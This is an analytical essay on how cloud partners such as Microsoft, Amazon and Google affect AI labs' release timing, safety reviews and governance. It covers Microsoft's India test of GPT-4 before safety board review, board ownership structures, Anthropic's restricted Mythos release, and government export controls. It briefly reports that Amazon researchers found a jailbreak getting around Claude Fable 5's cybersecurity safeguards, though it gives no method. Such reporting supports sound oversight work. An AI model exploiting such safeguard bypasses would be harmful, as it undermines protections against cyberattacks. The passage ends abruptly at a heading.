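Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before people could use them. It covered both companies' products, so in principle it could have stopped either company from releasing a model too early. It also considered individual changes to a model. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, who relied on Altman and his staff to tell them what the safety board had decided.

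Microsoft and OpenAI both publicly described the board as joint in 2023, though some accounts of the Musk trial call it an internal OpenAI body. If it was internal, its reviews could not bind Microsoft unless Microsoft had agreed to accept the results.

Microsoft gave some Bing users in India access to a version of GPT-4 before the safety board had evaluated it. This probably happened in late 2022, between the end of GPT-4's main training and the launch of the new Bing. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the incident in her testimony at the Musk trial.

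Campbell did not think this version of GPT-4 was very dangerous, but she thought the companies needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety procedures that people could rely on them to follow. If a company ignores a review when little is at stake, its staff may expect to ignore the next one too.

The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. So some people at OpenAI must have known of the plan, but its directors apparently did not. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

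Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Microsoft's 2023 statement referred to "earlier models", which may accurately describe the first tests in 2020, but it did not mention that a later test had used GPT-4. Microsoft's confirmation makes this the most certain of the disputed cases, since it no longer depends on the memory of OpenAI's former staff.

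In the test, some members of the public used GPT-4 months before OpenAI released it, and Microsoft did not wait for the safety review that was supposed to come first. It is still unclear how many people used the model, and whether Microsoft deliberately ignored the board or one of its teams failed to realise that a small test needed approval.

**Changes to GPT-4.** OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint safety board had approved. In winter 2022 Altman told them it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. This case concerns Altman's honesty with his directors, and there is no sign that Microsoft asked him to misreport the decision. But directors who believed the board had approved all three changes would have had little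 reason to ask about them.

Mira Murati, who had become OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified about a dispute over whether a later GPT-4 model needed a safety board review. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model could skip it. Lawyers asked Murati whether she believed Altman had told her the truth, and she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

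According to the website AI Directory, Murati checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer, and found that Kwon's account differed. She sent the model to the safety board anyway. If her account is right, Altman's statement could have let the model skip the review.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. If this is the model Murati described, the two accounts conflict. Her sworn account of her own actions deserves more weight than a lawyer's description of what he hoped to prove. Molo presented his version as an assumption in questions to an expert witness on nonprofit governance, whose job was not to judge whether it was true.

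Altman might have wanted to skip the review to please Microsoft, to stay ahead of rivals or because he thought the model was too similar to GPT-4 to need one. The testimony does not establish which. Lopatto, who covered the trial, noted that Microsoft's lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses to confirm that Microsoft was not present at the events they described. That seems a fair defence for the conversation between Altman and Murati, but it does not apply to the test in India, which Microsoft ran itself.

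Even when the safety board did review a model, it might not have caught much. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and that the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A company could therefore get approval for a model and still release it with faults like those in Bing chat. In these early years, the board may have been most useful for making someone at each company stop and ask whether a model was ready.

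### When a partner can release the model itself

Under its licence, Microsoft could put GPT-4 into Bing without changing OpenAI's mind, so two companies were deciding when people could use the model. The faster one determined when the public first got access:

first public access = the earlier of (lab's launch date, partner's launch date)

Suppose a lab has a working model in week 4 but plans to test its safety for eight more weeks and launch in week 12. If its partner releases a product using the model in week 6, the public has access from then on. If the lab then finds a serious fault in week 9, the partner's customers have already been exposed to it for three weeks. The lab can fix its own version, but it has to persuade the partner to update or withdraw the product. A parity clause has the opposite effect, since it makes both companies wait for the slower one.

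The partner's launch also gives the lab less reason to keep waiting. After week 6, the extra tests protect only the lab's own customers instead of everyone who might use the model, and some of those customers may have left to use the partner's product. Even a lab that wanted to be careful might then decide that the remaining safety benefit is too small to justify waiting. As far as anyone outside can tell, OpenAI kept to its schedule for GPT-4, but it had to wait only five more weeks.

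A lab could avoid this problem by keeping an unfinished model from its partner, if the licence allows that. But early access gives the partner time to prepare its data centres and products, and its engineers may find faults that the lab missed. The safety guardrails in the October 2025 agreement could limit what Microsoft does with a powerful model, but the companies have published few details.

Another remedy is a joint safety board, which can require both companies to wait for the same decision. But Microsoft bypassed the board for the test in India, and there is no public record of a penalty. A stronger arrangement would let the lab withdraw the partner's access to a model that had not passed review, or at least require the partner to shut down the product until the model passed.

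Amazon and Google do not appear to have the same freedom to launch a Claude model that Anthropic is holding back, although redactions in Anthropic's contracts leave some doubt. If they don't, Anthropic's decision to wait is more effective than OpenAI's was in early 2023, because no partner can release the model in the meantime.

### The missing record on Amazon and Google

Nothing comparable to Nadella's texts appears to be public from Amazon or Google. The "core ask" in the FTC study may have come from one of them, but it was a general demand, not a request about a particular launch. A less prominent report of a specific request may exist, particularly for Google, whose dealings with Anthropic have received less attention on this point.

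Amazon used Claude in Alexa+, a version of its Alexa voice assistant that can hold longer conversations and carry out tasks. A company planning a major consumer launch might well press its supplier to deliver a better model in time. If the model arrived late, Amazon would have to postpone the launch or settle for a weaker assistant.

The documents that have emerged concern cost instead. Business Insider obtained internal Amazon papers from late 2025 and early 2026, which TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarises in Chinese. The papers describe how Amazon moved requests from Claude to its own models. To avoid running a large model every time, it also stored answers for reuse and gave more predictable responses to some requests.

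These changes made Alexa+ less dependent on Anthropic's next release, which should reduce Amazon's need to press for one. They may also have strengthened Amazon's bargaining position, because Amazon can credibly threaten to buy less if it can switch to its own model. But the summary doesn't include launch dates, and Amazon was already offering Alexa+ to customers by the time of the documents, so any pressure over the original launch would have come earlier.

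It is also hard to tell from a joint announcement who chose the date. On 2 December 2026 Amazon introduced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which lets businesses build agents that stay within their AWS environment. Amazon usually holds re:Invent, its annual cloud conference, around that time and likes to have new products to present. Amazon might have requested the date, or both companies might have considered it a good time to attract customers. An outsider would need the original schedule to know which.

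The lack of evidence would mean more if such requests normally became public. Nadella's texts stayed private for about three years and became public only because Musk sued OpenAI and Microsoft. A search in 2025 for a Microsoft request about ChatGPT subscriptions would have found nothing, even though the request existed. No comparable lawsuit has exposed messages between Anthropic and executives at Amazon or Google. The companies have no duty to publish those messages, and a request made by phone may leave no written record.

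A short calculation shows how much the silence should count. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the evidence, that a partner has pressed a lab about a launch date. Let *d* be the chance that such pressure would have become public by now. If nobody reports pressure that did not happen, then:

chance of pressure, given silence = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 50%. If lawsuits and leaks would have revealed the pressure 60% of the time, silence lowers the estimate to 29%. If they would have revealed it only 5% of the time, silence lowers it to 49%. These numbers are illustrative, but Amazon and Google are probably much closer to the second case. Silence about them is therefore little reason to think they behave differently from Microsoft, and no reason to assume they behave the same way.

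### Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon affected the availability of a Claude model by reporting a safety problem. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around such safeguards, which they believed could give users information useful in an attack. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

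Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to make the company's part look accidental. An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss details of any such conversations.

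The next day, government officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and a related model, Mythos, citing a national security threat that they did not explain. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

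The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling the models worldwide, Reuters reported in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026). Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, pointed out that the ban covered even Canadian and British staff who worked on the models at Anthropic. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, following a review of the security concerns.

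Amazon's warning probably contributed to the order, which came a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent and concerned the same kind of flaw. But the government might have acted without him, since Reuters' source said he was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, and the administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The government, rather than Amazon, also chose export controls, and the known accounts do not show that Jassy wanted the model withdrawn.

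Amazon's interests were mixed. Its large stake in Anthropic could lose value if a flagship model became unavailable shortly before a planned stock market listing, but Amazon could also suffer if criminals misused a model it offered to its own customers. Whatever its motives, Amazon's researchers found a possible flaw within two days of the launch. If they had found the jailbreak a week earlier, Anthropic could have repaired the safeguard before anyone outside the two companies was using the model.

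## Vetoes, board influence and who owns the lab

When Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Claude Fable 5, Amazon owned a large part of Anthropic but had no vote in the company. It could warn Anthropic and talk to officials, but it could not order Anthropic to withdraw the model. Microsoft had more formal power over OpenAI, including a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, but no known right to approve a launch. Microsoft's strongest known intervention, in November 2023, did not rely on the veto.

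### Microsoft's veto over "Major Decisions"

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had just set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit. The investors became limited partners, who supply money but don't run the business. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to the partners, and any merger or dissolution.

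A Major Decision needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so the others could not outvote it. If its $1 billion was 85% of the total, the others had contributed about $176 million and would have needed to add more than $820 million to approve a Major Decision without Microsoft.

Public accounts of the list don't mention model launches, though the list may be incomplete. The launch of ChatGPT also suggests that Microsoft had no veto over launches. Microsoft had only a few weeks' notice. With a veto, it could have made OpenAI wait until the new Bing was ready, although it might have decided not to.

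A veto also gives a partner no power to make a lab act. Microsoft could stop OpenAI from merging with another company but could not force it to merge, and a veto over launches would let a partner delay a model but not demand it sooner. A partner that wants something else has to offer its consent in exchange.

### What Microsoft received for its consent in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft's veto covered this change, even though Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board.

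Microsoft was in a strong position because OpenAI had a deadline. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could block that money too by withholding its approval. On 11 September the two companies signed a memorandum giving them 45 days to agree on final terms. They completed the deal on 28 October, two days after the period ended.

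Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated OpenAI's value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated it at $353 billion. Microsoft was exchanging a claim on profits, capped at $92 billion according to FTC staff, for a percentage of the new company. A lower valuation would presumably have justified a larger percentage. Microsoft's stake was 32.5% in the memorandum and fell to 27% after the SoftBank round.

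Besides the stake, Microsoft secured the cloud spending, the longer licence and the API exclusivity in the October 2025 agreement. The exclusivity directly limited where OpenAI could sell a model. So although Microsoft's veto apparently didn't cover launches, it helped the company obtain terms that affected them.

It is hard to tell how much influence the veto added, because Microsoft was also OpenAI's main supplier and already had a licence to its technology. OpenAI also gained from the deal, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

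The veto came from the old partnership agreement, so the restructuring presumably ended it unless the companies agreed to a similar right in the new corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new corporation's directors, so Microsoft's 27% stake does not give it control of the board.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Thursday 16 November 2023, OpenAI's directors told Mira Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day, Pacific time. Murati had called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The board had not consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

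The board's public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from his board seat. By that night Brockman, the head of research and several other researchers had resigned. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the OpenAI shares they had been promised but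 did not yet own.

On Sunday Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear replaced Murati as interim chief executive. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

By Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return, and he asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible new directors. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate, and Scott gave a "strong no" to an unnamed candidate. Smith objected to Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, because he was "so mercurial". Altman wanted to accept Summers anyway and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with Summers, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo as directors.

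GeekWire calls Microsoft's role close to a "shadow veto", but Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. In the published messages, the names of people who did not join are redacted, and so is every name that Nadella and Scott suggested. Microsoft therefore apparently kept out the people it rejected most firmly but failed to get its own suggestions appointed.

There is no good evidence that the board dismissed Altman over a particular release. Its statement concerned his honesty, though directors felt poorly informed about releases, among other subjects. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months but acknowledged he had probably not emailed it about this launch. If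 Microsoft did have a few weeks' notice, it knew about ChatGPT before some of OpenAI's own directors.

### How a job offer can defeat a board

Microsoft weakened the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Altman by giving employees somewhere else to work, even though nobody outvoted the directors. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the data centres to run it, so it mainly lacked the staff. If they had moved, the board would have controlled a company without most of the people who built its models.

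An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up any unvested shares and has to find another job. Microsoft's offer removed much of that risk. The $25 billion estimate comes to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, a rough indication of how much they might otherwise have lost by leaving.

The offer also became more attractive as more people seemed likely to accept it. Suppose a researcher is due to receive $10 million of the lab's shares, and a partner offers to match that amount if they join it. If only a few colleagues plan to leave, the shares will probably keep most of their value, so the researcher gains little by moving. But if nine in ten plan to leave, the lab may collapse and the shares may be worth only $1 million. The researcher then has a strong reason to accept, even if they would have preferred that everyone stayed.

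But employees had started resigning before Microsoft announced its offer, and many were loyal to Altman, so the board might have had to take him back even without the offer. Nadella testified that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Microsoft may have been trying mainly to protect its investment.

The same mechanism could affect a release if a board and a chief executive disagreed about it. Suppose a board orders a lab to hold back a model for three months and the chief executive refuses. The board's last resort is to dismiss him. If a partner is ready to hire him and every employee who follows, the board may give in or not issue the order in the first place. Most disagreements about launches would not go this far, because a short delay would do employees little harm and some of them may support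 it. The 2023 crisis is not known to have changed the date of any release.

Amazon or Google would find it much harder to do this to Anthropic. Its public offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the shares still owed to employees came to 3% of that, a partner would have to offer $45 billion to match them. Neither Amazon nor Google appears to have a licence to keep developing Claude, so the people they hired would also have to work on a different model.

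### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's partners have a financial stake in the company but no say in who runs it. According to its October prospectus, Anthropic has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
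| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from one share | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, from one share | No |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, to help it balance profit with its public purpose. Its trustees are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four current members, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, so the partners cannot fill the trust with people who favour faster launches.

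The trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. The general vote decides the other three seats, and the founders hold a majority of that vote through their single Class F share. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect four directors after the founders left.

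Amazon and Google cannot vote in either election. If a partner sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes an ordinary voting share, and the buyer gets the vote. Even a partner with voting shares would have only indirect influence over a launch, because shareholders elect directors and do not normally vote on individual products.

The trust's control may be weaker than four seats out of seven suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, noted that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026. Its directors therefore held only three of the six occupied seats. Under the rules at that time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have decided a tied vote. If the trust had wanted its directors to delay a release against his wishes, it might first have had to fill the empty seat.

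Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop some company decisions. It is unclear whether those decisions include model releases.

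A partner could still influence a dispute between the trust and the founders. Amazon could not vote for either side, but it could offer the founders money or promise their staff jobs, as Microsoft did for Altman. This is slightly harder at Anthropic because, according to Rijo, employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor. Staff who moved to Amazon might therefore lose their vote on any attempt to overrule the trust, although they could vote before leaving.

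Anthropic also once had a rule similar to OpenAI's Major Decisions. According to loops, former versions of its charter required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by preferred shareholders. With a full board, 61% meant five directors, one more than the trust could elect. A confidential agreement listed the matters, so outsiders could not tell whether any concerned a release. By early October 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule, although loops thought a separate investors' agreement probably gave the same director some powers. Yasmin Razavi, who held the seat at the time, came from the venture capital firm Spark Capital, not from a cloud partner.

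### Limits on Amazon's and Google's stakes

Lichtenberg reported from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the public offering. These figures are slightly lower than the projections from two days earlier and exclude the extra shares that the underwriters could buy.

Anthropic's contracts also let Amazon convert its notes into shares only while its stake remains at or below 12%. Amazon can waive this limit by itself, so the limit gives Anthropic little protection. Amazon chose not to waive it for the offering, but would own 23.6% if it converted all its notes. Investors sometimes accept such limits for their own benefit, since a larger stake can bring extra accounting or regulatory duties.

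Google's stake could not exceed 15% and came with no votes, board seat or observer, according to court documents that became public in 2025. Its stake after the offering would be within that limit, but it is unclear whether the limit still applies after the new investments of 2026.

More non-voting shares would give either company a larger financial interest in Anthropic, but not necessarily a reason to favour an early launch. In the earlier example, an eight-week delay cost Anthropic about $1 billion in sales, and Amazon's share of that loss would be less than $150 million. Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the offering price, so a harmful launch that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would cost Amazon about $16 billion, more than 100 times as much. A delay could also lower the share price if investors took it as a sign that the new model was weak.

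Besides its stake in Anthropic, Amazon owns part of OpenAI and sells its own Nova models. If a late Claude model sends customers to OpenAI or Nova, Amazon recovers some of what it loses through Anthropic. As a shareholder, it may therefore have less reason than Anthropic's other owners to object to a delay.

### When an owner is also a supplier

Suppose Anthropic wants to postpone a model from late November to February, but Amazon wants to present the model at its annual conference in early December. Under Anthropic's share structure, Amazon cannot remove the directors who support the delay, elect others who oppose it, or outvote the founders even with Google's help.

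It does much less to limit the harm their decision might cause. Anthropic may need Amazon's agreement to get more chips than the contract guarantees, and it depends on Amazon to sell many of its models. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, including rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that these rights do not prove that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic.

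The private share sale in November increased this overlap. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and TSMC Partners (part of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer) all bought Class N shares. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through other companies. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock, so it now owns part of Anthropic as well as supplying it with equipment and offering loans to help pay for that equipment.

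In its final prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic says its partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warns that these companies may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, has invested in OpenAI. If chips were scarce when both labs planned to launch a model, Amazon could affect the order of the launches by deciding which lab received capacity first.

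Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some help in refusing a partner. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors who delay a model for safety reasons can point to this duty if shareholders complain about lost profit. But the duty lets them decide how much weight to give each consideration, and it does not require Amazon to provide extra chips.

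### Advance notice and inside information

A partner can influence a release without a veto or a vote if it hears about the plan early enough to object. FTC staff found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company's senior executives a chance to consult with or advise the lab. A right to advance notice of important decisions may have a similar effect, but staff did not publish which decisions counted as important, so it is unclear whether a launch would qualify.

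Advance notice can also slow a launch by itself:

earliest launch = day the lab tells its partner + notice period

Suppose a lab must give its partner 14 days' notice before releasing a model, and learns on Monday that a rival will release one on Friday. The lab cannot respond with its own launch that week unless the partner waives the notice. The delay might prevent a rushed release, but it also gives the partner two weeks to ask for changes or prepare a competing product.

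A board seat is another way to get information, though Microsoft's experience suggests that it can be of limited use. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, served on both Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards for more than three years. He was still on both when Microsoft launched Bing chat, and left OpenAI's in March 2023. This connected the companies directly, but a person who sits on two boards has duties to both companies and is not supposed to share one company's secrets with the other. OpenAI's directors knew little about ChatGPT's launch, so Microsoft probably learned more through its daily work with OpenAI's staff.

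After the 2023 crisis, Microsoft took an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, including through regular stakeholder meetings. An observer might have warned Microsoft that the board was losing confidence in Altman, but OpenAI had other ways to tell Microsoft about a coming model.

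Engineers can learn about a release much earlier than directors. According to FTC staff, the partnerships may allow hyperscalers and labs to place engineers in each other's companies. An engineer adapting a model to the partner's chips needs to know when it will be ready and may notice that a test has gone badly. Sharing this information can help both companies, especially if a parity clause requires them to launch together. The partner may also learn about a possible delay while the lab is still deciding, when an objection is most likely to make a difference.

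Partners also receive data on models' performance, the lab's finances and its future infrastructure needs, which could show them when the lab is most vulnerable. If a lab is $1 billion short of a revenue target in October, a partner that sees these figures knows the lab might lose its next investment if its November launch is postponed. The partner could then ask for concessions that the lab would have refused earlier in the year.

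FTC staff were more concerned that hyperscalers might use information about a lab's technology, customers and revenue to develop rival models. Staff presented this as a possibility and did not publish an example. A lab can try to keep such information from its partner's model developers, but it cannot hide everything from the partner. If it needs thousands more chips to serve a new model in June, it has to tell the company that supplies them before June.

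## When labs held back, and other reasons they move fast

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model, even though its partners supplied much of its computing power and brought in nearly half of its revenue. OpenAI has rushed launches without any known request from Microsoft. Both kinds of cases are evidence that partners are not the main reason labs release models quickly, though some are weaker evidence than they first appear.

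### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, after a data leak revealed the model in March, and gave it only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model's skill at finding software flaws would make large cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic later found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

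Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. Eleven other organisations joined at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to its programme page, *Project Glasswing*. It also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model not on commercial sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available, but it wanted users eventually to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", as quoted by the AI platform WaveSpeed.

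Cloud partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped run the restricted release by offering Mythos to approved participants through their marketplaces. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that it and Anthropic were taking a "deliberately cautious approach to release". Google Cloud offered the model privately to a select group of customers.

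All three partners had good reasons to accept this arrangement. They could use Mythos to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar, and they could offer it to their most important customers. Amazon and Google both promised large new investments in Anthropic that month, so the restriction evidently did not deter them from investing. Nobody knows what would have happened if Amazon had wanted to sell Mythos to everyone in April and Anthropic had refused.

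On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 blocks certain requests about biology and cybersecurity and usually passes them to an older, less powerful model. Vetted partners got a separate version, Mythos 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards and said the company had wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could".

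### Caution or a shortage of chips

OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had held Mythos back because it lacked computing power, according to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors, so it had an interest in this explanation. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had no such interest, also thought Anthropic might lack the computing power to share Mythos widely, AI Directory reported. Anthropic maintained that its only motive was safety, Lee (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*.

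The prices give the shortage explanation some support. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million that the model produced. In June it charged 60% less for Fable 5, at $10 and $50. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run such models, or it may have had more chips, since its large contracts with Google and Amazon began in April and May. But it was also improving its safeguards during those weeks, so either the shortage or the safeguards could explain the June date.

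Caution explains Anthropic's choice of customers better than a chip shortage does. A company short of chips would normally serve whoever pays most, but Anthropic gave security teams free use. It also kept some restrictions after it had enough chips for a public launch. Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity requests even from paying customers, which a shortage cannot explain. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, customers could later get the updated Fable 5.1 through all three large clouds, but organisations still had to ask Anthropic, AWS or Google Cloud for access to Mythos 5.1.

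Both explanations are probably partly right. Caution explains who got Mythos, and a chip shortage may have made Anthropic more willing to wait. The company earned about $126 million a day in the second quarter. If a general release would have added 10% to that, waiting nine weeks cost about $800 million in sales. If Anthropic had only enough chips to serve a quarter of the extra demand, waiting cost about $200 million. Both estimates are illustrative, and the company's internal forecasts from March would show which is closer.

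A shortage would also make Amazon and Google part of the cause, even if neither of them wanted a delay.

### Restraint at OpenAI

OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity skills only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios. It has done this while depending on Microsoft and, more recently, Amazon. As with Mythos, a cloud provider has its own reasons to keep these models away from attackers.

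In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it considered the model too dangerous to publish. Two students matched its performance a few months later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Microsoft had not yet invested in OpenAI when OpenAI withheld the model, so the case is weak evidence about whether a dependent lab can resist its partner.

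### When the government asked labs to wait

Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily. In June 2026, the US government began to limit releases. It first placed Fable 5 under export controls after Amazon's warning, then asked OpenAI to hold back a model before launch.

David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or take the model down (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic considered the flaws minor. It said rival models could find the same software vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find such vulnerabilities a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

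Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. The Decoder reported that five other companies had helped trigger the crackdown. In this case, the lab wanted to keep selling the model, while at least one partner was worried about it.

About two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Miami Herald reported that Altman told staff officials would approve access "customer by customer".

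OpenAI complied on 26 June, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, but objected publicly that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, and the company scheduled its public release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The request therefore delayed general access by about 13 days.

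Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for labs to share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. Trump promised in the order that this would not become a licensing regime. After the government shut down Fable 5, however, a lab might reasonably doubt that it could refuse a voluntary request. Fear probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the government's order against Anthropic.

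Both government delays are far better documented than any delay caused by a partner. Reporters learned which offices made the request to OpenAI, what Altman thought of it and when the restriction ended. Comparable facts about a partner would settle many of the doubtful cases.

### What Anthropic says about slowing down alone

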